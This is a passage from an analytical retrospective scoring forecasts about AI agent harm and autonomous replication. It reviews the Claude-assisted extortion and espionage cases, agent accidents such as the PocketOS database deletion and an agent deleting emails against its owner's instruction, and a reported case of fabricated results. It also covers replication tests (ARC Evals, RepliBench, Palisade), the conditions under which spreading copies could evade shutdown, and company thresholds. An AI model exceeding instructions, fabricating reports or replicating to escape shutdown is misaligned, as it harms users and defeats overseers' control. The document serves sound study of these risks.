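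Klein's phrase is probably a little too strong. The report also describes Claude as a "technical consultant" as well as an operator, and as giving "real-time assistance" during the break-ins. That sounds more like skilled help to a person than a program left to run alone. Still, the question was about an agent that somebody used to do harm, so the agent did not need to act alone to qualify.

The evidence is the weaker point. Anthropic named no victims and did not say whether anyone paid, and the ransom notes it printed are labeled as simulations. The Japan Times (2025), like other outlets, attributed its account to the company. Only Anthropic has records of what its agent did, but it also sells the product and benefits from looking vigilant. On the other hand, a company gains little by announcing that its product helped someone extort hospitals. The basic story is probably true, but how much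 of the work the agent did is less certain.

### Espionage, November 2025

Eleven weeks later, on 13 November, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked Claude into treating its attacks as defensive testing. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to get into about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

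Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. That is a share of the work, not of the important decisions. HackerNoon's *The First Autonomous AI Cyber Attack Exposed* explained that Claude reported results it had made up, so people had to check everything by hand. The checks slowed the attack to human speed, but HackerNoon expected this accidental protection to weaken as models improved.

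Other critics suspected marketing. A commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's post *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) called the announcement a "puff piece" for Claude's abilities and said that language models do not understand context at all. The suspicion is reasonable. The argument about understanding matters less, because an agent can steal data without understanding context in whatever sense the commenter meant.

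The espionage campaign is stronger evidence of autonomy than the extortion case but weaker evidence of harm, because the damage from stolen secrets is hard for outsiders to see. Someone who thinks an agent must do most of the work to be "like Auto-GPT" could reasonably choose the espionage campaign as the first qualifying event instead.

### Misuse and accidents in 2026

After these two cases, misuse was no longer unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases it describes, agents carried out or coordinated the attacks, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

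A Russian-speaking spy operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Agents did nearly all the work in another of their break-ins, which gave them access to the data of about 200 customers of a software company.

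This report revived the old complaint about evidence. The National (2026) quoted an X user who said that Anthropic was making more claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeated them without question. But Microsoft had already published its own findings in July on one of the methods the Russian-speaking group used, which gave the claims some outside support.

Other companies and victims reported cases. The security firm Sysdig described a ransomware operation, JadePuffer, in which an agent seemed to perform nearly every stage without continuous human help, although Digital Trends cautioned "if confirmed". The AI Incident Database lists attacks that used AI agents against Taiwanese government systems, Thailand's finance ministry, and healthcare organizations in Argentina. It also lists a $6.34 billion breach of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which hackers reportedly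 used an internal AI tool. If that tool worked as an agent and carried out much of the attack, the breach would be by far the most expensive case of misuse to date.

Accidents grew more serious too. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes booking software for rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, and customers lost reservations and records, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Unlike the Replit deletion, this hurt people who had never chosen to use the agent. In July an OpenAI agent that was supposed to clean up the investor Matt Shumer's Mac deleted most of the files in his home directory, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*.

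An OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails although its owner had told it only to suggest deletions. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent lost this instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation to save space.

Some accidents involved no deletion. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software matplotlib, closed a change proposed by an agent, and the agent then published a post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". According to the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh disputed the post's claims and worried about his reputation, and nobody identified the agent's operator. It is therefore unclear whether anyone asked the agent to write the post.

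The two main catalogs seem to differ on whether accidents are more common than misuse. Wang and colleagues found 72 incidents since January 2025 in which agents caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, and 62 of them had no attacker. Kumar and colleagues have 81 records of real harm in which a generative AI agent acted, including 44 attacks and 34 accidents. Most of the gap is probably because Wang and colleagues left out incidents caused by a malicious owner, such as the extortion campaign, where the criminal was the agent's user.

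Both catalogs also depend on what people publish. Wang and colleagues' main sample has 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from January to October 2026, and incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Far more people were using agents by then, and more people were looking for failures, so these figures don't show that each agent became more dangerous. The figures also include some break-ins during AI companies' own tests. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against treating their counts as failure rates.

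### The score

The extortion campaign is the earliest event that meets a plain reading of the question. The report came out 809 days after the question closed, and the crowd's median had implied 330. The ratio is

809 / 330 ≈ 2.5,

so the first serious harm took about two and a half times as long as the crowd expected. It came 479 days after the median date, or nearly 16 months. Measuring both waits from the day the question opened lowers the ratio only to 2.3.

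Its place in the distribution needs some interpolation. The crowd had put 75% of its probability before 13 January 2025 and 95.7% before 30 December 2026, which is 716 days later. The extortion report came 226 days into that stretch. If the crowd spread the remaining 20.7 points evenly, the report fell at

75 + 20.7 × 226/716 ≈ 81.5,

or about the 82nd percentile. Forecasts usually thin out towards later dates, and if this one did so at a constant rate, the answer is the 86th. The crowd had therefore given a chance of roughly 14 to 18% to a wait at least this long. That is an overestimate of the danger, but not a terrible one.

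The crowd was right to be nearly sure that serious harm would come within three and a half years, but much too confident that it would come within the first two. It gave a 75% chance of harm by 13 January 2025, and nothing qualified by then. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.56, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The crowd also gave a 95.7% chance of harm by 30 December 2026, which proved right and scores 0.002.

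Choosing a different event changes the size of the error:

| First qualifying event | Date of report | Percentile | Months after median | Actual wait / forecast wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood Research's desktop | October 2024 | about 66th | 5 | 1.5 |
| Replit deletion | 18 July 2025 | 80th to 84th | 14 | 2.3 |
| Extortion with Claude Code | 27 August 2025 | 82nd to 86th | 16 | 2.5 |
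| Espionage campaign | 13 November 2025 | 84th to 88th | 18 | 2.7 |
| PocketOS deletion | 27 April 2026 | 89th to 92nd | 24 | 3.2 |
| Nothing by 5 December 2026 | – | above the 95th | more than 31 | more than 3.8 |

The forecast looks quite good if one broken desktop computer counts as significant harm. Readers who count only accidents that hurt outsiders would naturally choose PocketOS. The last row is for readers who require a disaster, or stronger evidence than a company's word. Even by the loosest standard, the first harm came after the median forecast date, so the crowd expected it too early. Only a qualifying event from before May 2024 would change that conclusion.

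### Why the crowd expected harm so soon

Part of the answer is that the question's conditions looked easy to meet, since they required only one malicious person anywhere in the world and one report. ChaosGPT had already shown that people would try to cause harm with an agent.

There was also a theory that agents were about to improve quickly. Herd had written in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* that programs like AutoGPT "may fan the sparks of AGI in GPT-4 into a fire". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board. If GPT-4 already had most of the necessary intelligence, better scaffolds might be enough to make it dangerous. Hobbyists could write scaffolds in an evening, so on this theory eleven months was a long time for agents to improve.

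The forecasters were also few and self-selected. *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* (NMorrison, 2023), a question from the same month, drew 226 forecasters, about five times as many. Their final forecast was 1%, and the question resolved no. Metaculus users evidently didn't believe every claim about agents, although a deadline only weeks away made that question easier to forecast. The people who forecast the first serious harm may have been more worried than most. Metaculus's date range, which ended in December 2026, may also have pulled their answers earlier, but it's hard to tell from the combined forecast alone.

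The Metaculus forecasters seem to have missed how little an unreliable agent adds to a criminal's options. A fraudster in 2023 could already ask a chatbot for a convincing email and send it by hand, which worked better than using AutoGPT, which got stuck in loops. Agents became worth using for crime only when they could complete long tasks, and by the summer of 2025 an agent could help one person attack 17 organizations in about a month.

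Serious harm may also have come earlier and gone unreported. Anthropic found the extortion campaign because the criminal was using its service, where it could look for abuse. It could not have checked an open-weight model running on a private computer. But the question was about the first report, so unreported harm would not make the forecast more accurate.

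## ARC Evals' 2023 warning about self-replicating agents

The Metaculus question required only one malicious person and an agent good enough to help. In August 2023 ARC Evals warned about an agent that could support and copy itself with no person involved, which is much harder. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents built on the best models of the day were nowhere near this autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), but they would not say the same of the next generation of models. Their caution was justified, although the models of 2025 still fell well short of ARA. By early 2026 the best agent in one test broke into an easy target and installed a working language model there in most of its attempts.

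### The twelve tasks

ARC Evals built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and gave each agent one try at each of 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a computer's files. Harder tasks included creating a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a photograph, and finding the email addresses of two people who had recently joined a company. The hardest tasks included getting a student's Harvard login by phishing (the student had agreed to this) and retraining a small open-weight model to handle longer texts.

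All 12 tasks were meant to be easier than ARA. An agent that could replicate in the real world should manage most or all of them. Failing many is therefore good evidence that an agent can't replicate, but passing them all is much weaker evidence that it can.

The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs and partly completed another 3. All four agents found the password. Two looked up a vote count on Wikipedia, two made a phone call through an online service, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

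Many runs ended with the agent repeating a step that had already failed. For one agent, this happened in more than half of the unfinished tasks. Agents also invented results, such as names and email addresses for the company's new employees. They often misdiagnosed errors, so an agent might blame invalid login details for a bug in its code. The agents also had a poor grasp of their own situation. One task was to make sure that the agent's own software always restarted after a crash. The Claude agent tested its solution with a command that would have shut down the agent itself if its software had been running on the same machine.

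The most successful agent took more than a hundred actions on the phishing task without completing it. It had not told its helper agent that the target was at Harvard, so its fluent, personalized email was based on research about the wrong person. Its fake login page was unconvincing, and the agent eventually got stuck on a web host's sign-up form.

Soon afterwards, a programmer built a similar GPT-4 agent on a laptop and got slightly better results. It completed every task that any of ARC Evals' agents had completed. After two or three hours of work on its prompt, it also created the Bitcoin wallet and made some progress on the dog task. It did slightly worse at installing a language model on a rented server. The programmer didn't try the last three tasks, expecting the agent to fail them.

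The 9 out of 48 was therefore not the most GPT-4 could do, as Kinniment and colleagues stressed. Their results show a larger difference between two versions of the model. The released version of GPT-4 completed four tasks, while a pre-release version with nearly the same scaffold completed only one. OpenAI had trained the released version further to be more helpful and less harmful. That training has no obvious connection to replication, but it seems to have made the model a better agent.

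### What ARC Evals predicted

The study made several claims about the future, some much firmer than others.

ARC Evals was firmest about the models it had tested. It said the agents were "far from capable of ARA" (autonomous replication and adaptation), and that casual users of those versions of GPT-4 or Claude were highly unlikely to get close without fine-tuning, or further training. The record of AutoGPT and similar agents showed that this was correct.

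The well-known warning was about the next generation, which the study described as models with, for example, 100 times the effective compute. Kinniment and colleagues did not think their tests gave good assurance that such models would fall short of ARA, unless somebody tested them again during training. Someone who thought the chance of ARA was 5% could have signed this statement as easily as someone who thought it was 50%. (The Forecasting Research Institute did get probabilities, for a question about what ARC Evals would find by 2030.)

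ARC Evals also expected that fine-tuning could make agents built on existing models substantially more competent, even if nobody was aiming at ARA, and thought it plausible that scaffolds would improve rapidly. Faults such as getting stuck in loops seemed to them "unlikely to improve predictably as language models scale".

One of the study's authors also published a rough sketch of a danger threshold that August, without a date or probability. In this version, the agent starts in an unmonitored data center with internet access, its own weights and a modest amount of money. To reach the threshold, it must be able to earn more than it spends and use the profit to set up copies with about the same resources it started with. It must also be able to cope with the sort of changes a year might bring, such as tighter spam filters or a website closing, and be plausibly hard to shut down.

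The sketch deliberately set a low bar in some respects, because the author preferred a warning that came too early to one that came too late. An agent would only need to get from one copy to a few, and where a realistic test would be dangerous or illegal, the testers should assume that things go well for the agent.

No laboratory can check whether an agent would evade the police for a year, so the sketch listed tasks to test instead. One list had tasks that nearly any ARA-capable agent could do, many of them similar to ARC Evals' original 12. A much harder "borderline" list included building a booking website for a client who would pay about $2,000, and splitting a 30-billion-parameter model across eight processors without ready-made tools. A developer could promise not to train any model that could power an agent able to do, say, half the borderline tasks.

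### When models passed the 100-fold mark

Effective compute combines the amount of computing power used to train a model with improvements in how productively that power is used. If a new model used 10 times as much computing power as GPT-4, and better methods made each unit 10 times as productive, its effective compute would be 10 × 10 = 100 times GPT-4's.

A common rough assumption is that the computing power behind the largest models has grown about fourfold a year and that better methods have added a factor of about three. Effective compute would then grow 12-fold a year, and it would reach 100 times GPT-4's level after

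ln 100 / ln 12 ≈ 1.85 years,

which is about January 2025, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023. Yearly factors of three and two would give 2.6 years, or October 2025. So the "next generation" probably arrived some time in 2025.

The estimate is crude because these growth rates poorly capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which companies relied on more from late 2024 and which improved agents a great deal. The rest of the comparison doesn't depend on the exact month. Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025) both fall inside the range, and later tests of replication included both.

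### RepliBench and the Fudan experiments

In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a much larger set of tests, *RepliBench*. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of storage, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models on them.

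The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions counted. These scores are more generous than they look, because the model got ten tries at each task and needed to succeed only once. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰,

which passes 50% once *p* is above about 6.7%. Ten tries may be a fair allowance for copying a file. It is less fair for an identity check at a bank, where a failed try could get the agent's account closed.

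The models' main weaknesses did include passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. They could already rent cloud servers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy model weights out past simple security. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but that the ability "could soon emerge".

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, shows how results changed over time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and holding on to the machines.

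AISI's results don't show that earning money is easier for an agent than copying files, because the order depends on how far AISI simplified each task, and earning money is hard to simulate. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in reality, or that it would try to.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had reported a more dramatic result in March 2025. An agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, replicated itself in 70% of trials. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the agent already had direct access to the target. The agent didn't have to earn, buy or steal anything, because with that access, copying an open-weight model mostly means moving some large files and starting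 a program.

Whether this counts as self-replication depends partly on the definition. The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. That definition does not mention paying for the machines, so it is much easier to meet than ARA.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", the lowest grade on their scale. They had only two studies of it, the Fudan experiments and AISI's RepliBench, and judged that these pointed in opposite directions. The conflict seems smaller than that, because the Fudan team tested one stage of replication under favorable conditions and it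 worked, while AISI tested many stages and only some worked.

The grade also describes the quality of the evidence, not the chance that replication will happen. The review came out in October 2026 but covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the strongest results.

### The 2026 results

Those results come from Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities. In their tests, published in May 2026, an agent had to break into a server, install a language model and a scaffold there, and get the new copy to answer requests. Success rates rose steeply within a year:

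| Model | Released | Working copies | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so counting refusals as failures would lower its rate to 15%. Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of its 40 runs, and its rate would still be about 73%.

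Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the model's files in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. The 2025 models could break in, at least on targets this easy, but they usually failed to move more than 100 gigabytes of files and get the software to run. Models had become much better at both tasks by February 2026.

The Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, rather than copies of themselves, because outside users have no access to the Claude and GPT weights. The Qwen models copied themselves. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, runs on a single data-center processor and produced a working copy in 33% of its attempts. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a server in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first prompt.

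Air and colleagues built the targets themselves and made them easy. Each server had one simple flaw and none of the usual defenses, and it kept login details where real websites rarely do. They also told the agent which server to attack. A real-world agent would first have to find machines that it could reach and break into, and that had powerful enough processors. They think this search would probably be the main obstacle, but they did not test it.

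Anthropic then looked at far more common machines. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried.

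The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in a closed network of cloud machines imitating Android devices in four trials out of five. The researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model spread across 15 real TV boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes. This slow speed helps explain why Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to need days to double its numbers.

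Critics thought the experiments showed much less than the headline suggested. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that they involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the setup to succeed. Reuters also noted that the tests left out some security steps (*AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

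Kurtzer has a point. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login and were too small to run the model that directed the copying. That model stayed on a separate server, and the spread could not have continued without that server. But Zhou and Freeman disclosed these limits and described the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Kurtzer's objection also doesn't apply to Palisade's Qwen models, which broke into servers and ran on them.

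Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models should match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. They called the date a rough estimate, and on 5 December 2026 it was still a few weeks away.

### How much of ARA agents can now do

Agents have made much more progress on some parts of ARA than on others:

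| Part of ARA | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Earning money | Not shown beyond simplified tests |
| Turning money into computing power | Partly shown; agents can rent servers, but identity checks were a weak point in 2025 |
| Installing weights and scaffold on new machines | Shown in tests, on easy targets |
| Improving itself | Not part of these replication tests |
| Changing a failing plan | Much better than in 2023 |
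| Doing all of this without help | Not shown |

The biggest gap is that none of the tests that copied a model from start to finish required the agent to pay for its own computing. The sums are not large. Air and colleagues put the rent for a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so one copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running. The larger Qwen model needs $5 to $8 an hour, or $120 to $192 a day. To multiply, a copy would have to earn more than its own rent. Mustafa Suleyman's test, in which an agent has to make a million dollars, requires far more than a copy would need to keep running.

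The break-in tests matter because an agent that steals computing power doesn't have to pay for it. An agent that only hijacked machines would not strictly meet ARC Evals' definition, because it would not be making money, but it could still be dangerous.

Agents have become much better at changing plans since 2023. In Palisade's tests, some agents worked out that the model they were supposed to copy was also available on a public website and downloaded it from there, although nobody had suggested it. But these tasks are short and have a clear end, and running a hidden business for months would require much more adaptation.

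The 2025 models, with around 100 times GPT-4's effective compute, did not achieve ARA. Opus 4 completed a small part of it in 6% of attempts, and GPT-5 never did. The 2023 warning was an overestimate if read as a prediction that the next generation would replicate in the wild. But Kinniment and colleagues had said only that their tests couldn't exclude this, and the later record supports their caution. A developer who took the poor results of 2023 as lasting reassurance would have been badly wrong within three years, because the success rate in Palisade's test rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6 nine months later. At the growth rates used above, effective compute in February 2026 was between 200 and 1,400 times GPT-4's.

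The claim about fine-tuning was right if the reinforcement learning behind the newer models counts as fine-tuning, which is a reasonable reading. The claim about loops is harder to judge. Loops have become much less of a problem, but Kinniment and colleagues had doubted only that this progress would come predictably with scale. Training models to reason at length seems to have helped more than size alone, which fits their view. No one has published a curve that would have let a forecaster in 2023 predict when agents would stop getting stuck.

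### Company thresholds

AI companies adopted replication as a warning sign soon after ARC Evals' study, then gradually gave it less weight. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. According to Air and colleagues, autonomous replication was originally one of the abilities that would trigger ASL-3, the third of the policy's safety levels. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic demoted it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3 safeguards. In the third, from 2026, Anthropic removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

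OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework moved replication from the abilities the company tracks to a research category, so the ability no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model.

This is a better test of Mowshowitz's prediction that companies would change their standards when models reached them, because the earlier standard was in writing. The timing only partly supports him. Anthropic made its first change before the models that scored 6% and 0% on Palisade's test existed, so it was not about to fail a test like that one. The 2026 change seems to fit his prediction better, since it came in the same year that Anthropic's own model reached 81%.

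A more charitable explanation is that replication does no damage by itself, so a threshold for what the copies could do, such as serious hacking, may be closer to the danger. That argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the other thresholds would catch a model that was only moderately dangerous but very good at spreading, which is the combination ARC Evals had worried about.

According to Uuk and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. Uuk and colleagues treat autonomous replication as one of the properties that could lead to loss of control.

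### From replication to large-scale harm

ARC Evals, by then called METR, returned to the question in November 2024 with an analysis of "rogue replication". As Air and colleagues summarize it, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Both conditions matter, because a population of agents grows only while it adds copies faster than people remove them. If each copy makes *b* new copies a day and people shut down a fraction *d* of the population each day, then after *t* days an initial population *N*₀ becomes approximately

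*N*₀ e^((*b* − *d*)*t*).

Putting the speeds from Palisade's tests straight into this formula gives alarming results. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a security report that Air and colleagues cite. Starting from one copy, a population that doubled every hour would pass 16 million in a day.

That can't happen with agents that need powerful processors. Few servers on the open internet have such processors, and fewer still are easy to break into, so *b* would soon fall towards zero as the agents ran out of machines. The number of vulnerable machines would limit the population far more than the speed of copying. An agent that rented its servers could grow only as fast as its profits allowed.

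Household devices are so numerous that using them would remove much of the first limit, and the agent would pay no rent. Zhou and Freeman point out that a population spread across them would also have no central point where anyone could switch it off. But such devices can run only small models, and only slowly. At 43 minutes for a thousand tokens, a group of TV boxes would be too slow to commit fraud effectively. For now, the models that could spread most widely could also do the least per copy. That would change if small models kept improving, and they have been improving quickly.

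It is also unclear whether an agent would try to replicate without instructions. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. Air and colleagues cite another experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate, but these models were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines, so they may have treated making copies as part of the task. An agent that replicates for this reason could cause trouble even if it isn't trying to escape.

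A leading company's model would also have to get its own weights out or find a substitute, and then find enough hardware to run on. A person who deliberately released an open-weight agent would face neither difficulty, and could give the agent some money and a list of targets and restart it when it failed. If replicating agents do spread outside tests, the first cases will therefore probably be misuse by people who want the agents to spread.

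## The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts for 2030

ARC Evals never said how likely it thought an agent capable of ARA was, but a few months earlier 22 other people had estimated the probability of something very similar. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes their study, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. The study began two days after AutoGPT came out.

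The study followed a larger tournament in 2022, in which AI experts thought human extinction from AI was much more likely than superforecasters did. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political questions that resolve within a year or two. Neither group had persuaded the other, and the institute wanted to know why. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject and were concerned about AI. The institute expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

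For eight weeks the two groups read each other's arguments, debated online and talked in pairs on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their forecasts changed little. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously, not because of the skeptics' arguments.

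Much of the work went into finding cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about a bigger question. Here the bigger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The participants then spent up to ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. Nearly all of these questions had deadlines around 2030, and several concerned the dangers that people associated with agents. Participants who were worried about AI and participants who were not gave probabilities for the same questions, which was rare in 2023.

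### Replication, resources and shutdown

One of the one-hour questions was about ARC Evals. It asked whether ARC Evals, or a project with similar aims, would conclude by 31 December 2030 that leading models could do all of the following:

- devise effective strategies for autonomous replication, meaning detailed plans that a model could carry out to duplicate itself without direct human help;
- acquire the physical or digital resources that it needs to run and replicate;
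- "successfully evade being deactivated" in the wild, meaning outside a controlled environment.

The models must show these abilities in real-world conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. If evaluators disagree, a panel of experts decides what most of them believe.

The concerned group's median forecast was 25% and the skeptics' was 1%. Individual forecasts ranged from 3% to 60% among the concerned and from 0.0001% to 25% among the skeptics, eight of whom said 4% or less.

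The participants had already answered a ten-minute version of nearly the same question. The concerned group's median on that version was 40%, and the skeptics' was again 1%. The short version counted only ARC Evals' own findings, so its conditions were, if anything, harder to meet. The drop from 40% to 25% therefore suggests that more thought made the concerned group less confident. Their median on a question about escalating disasters also fell with more thought, from 9% to 5%.

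Some concerned participants gave low numbers because they thought evading deactivation was much harder than the rest. One, called Zoe in the study, reasoned that a model would have to hide its copies or defend them. Hiding them on rented cloud servers would be difficult because people could trace them through the servers' logs, so the model would probably have to hack into other hardware. Another, Ume, gave 6% and doubted that anyone would think it a good idea to test such abilities in a sufficiently open environment.

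A few skeptics gave fairly high numbers for almost the opposite reason. They thought an evaluator might announce a "yes" on weak evidence. Blake, who gave 15%, would have gone "far, far lower" if the question had required a model to do these things unprompted in the wild. Eve thought safety organizations had strong incentives to conclude that a model had technically met the criteria.

By December 2026 the three abilities had advanced unevenly. The first looks close to met, since agents in replication tests had installed working copies, not just planned to. The second is partly met, because a hijacked server is a digital resource, but the servers in those tests were much easier to break into than most real ones. The third is the main gap. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorized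 deployments but could not make them highly robust. That finding was about companies' own computers, not the open internet, but robustness against people who want to remove an agent is much the same as evading deactivation.

A "yes" still requires a realistic test of evasion and an evaluator willing to say that a model has all three abilities at once. METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, so the next relevant evidence may come soon.

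### What counts as evading deactivation

The criteria don't specify who is trying to shut the model down, how hard they try, or how long the model has to keep running, so it is hard to say what a realistic test would involve. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study was also unsure about this and offered two readings. In the easier one, an agent keeps copies with several cloud companies, pays for them in different ways, and starts a new copy whenever one is shut down. In the harder one, it breaks into secured private computing clusters and runs across them. The reader thought the harder version would require a team of human engineers, at least for a leading model that needs specialized hardware.

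The easier reading seems closer to the text, which requires only that models resist attempts to shut them down. That could range from surviving the closure of one account to the much harder task of surviving a joint effort by hosting companies and the police. Two careful panels could therefore resolve the question differently in 2030, even with the same evidence.

The participants also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Kim, a skeptic, would have raised the chance of an existential catastrophe from 0.02% to 5%, because an "AGI virus" that nobody could detect or hunt down seemed incredibly frightening. Ume would have lowered it from 60% to 3%, arguing that a dangerous model clever enough to do all this would probably not reveal it to testers, so one that did would most likely have goals compatible with ours. This argument seems weak now that evaluators routinely ask models to attempt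 dangerous tasks and the models often comply because they were asked.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that this was the best question in the study for bringing the two sides together, but on the study's measure the answer would remove only about 5% of their disagreement on average. In their example, a typical pair began 22.7 percentage points apart on the probability of existential catastrophe. A "no" in 2030 would narrow the gap to about 19 points, but a "yes" would widen it to about 30, because the concerned person's estimate would rise by many more points than the skeptic's.

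### A disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage

For one of the ten-minute questions, both groups estimated the probability that, by 2030, an AI system would cause a disaster that killed over 10,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage (at 2023 prices) within three days. The median was 17% for the concerned group and 3% for the skeptics.

The question doesn't define "cause", but the study defined it for a related one-hour question. More than 80% of a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, would have to believe that the event would not have passed the threshold without AI developments after 2022. This definition covers misuse as well as autonomous harm. It would include a terrorist using AI to make a much deadlier biological weapon, but not AI drones in the war in Ukraine, since similar violence could have happened without them. Damage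 means economic damage, and a fall in a company's share price is not enough.

No publicly known event had met this standard by December 2026. The Binance breach came closest in dollar terms, but $6.34 billion is well short of $10 billion, and the panel might not accept that AI caused the breach or that stolen cryptocurrency counts as economic damage.

The breach matters more for the related question, which described two disasters of increasing size. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second, within three years of the first, had to kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage. After an hour's thought, the concerned group gave this scenario a 5% chance and the skeptics gave it 0.25%. If a panel accepted the Binance breach as the first disaster, half of the scenario would already have happened. It is far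 from certain that a panel would accept it, and no event so far resembles the second disaster.

The three-day limit excludes a lot of harm that people would reasonably call serious. A fraud campaign that cost $12 billion over a year would not count, nor would hundreds of separate attacks like the extortion campaign of 2025. Even the concerned group thought a disaster this large and sudden was unlikely before 2030.

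### Disabling a system after power-seeking behavior

Another ten-minute question was whether AI developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own systems after it had shown at least one kind of "power-seeking behavior". The system must have cost at least $10 million to develop, and the developers may act voluntarily or because a regulator makes them. The concerned group's median was 30% and the skeptics' was 5%.

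The study listed the behaviors that qualify. The system must do at least one of these autonomously:

- requisition a large amount of computing power;
- open or take control of a bank account or crypto wallet;
- try to manipulate people into acting on its behalf;
- infiltrate the control system of infrastructure or a factory;
- acquire, seize or interfere with weapons;
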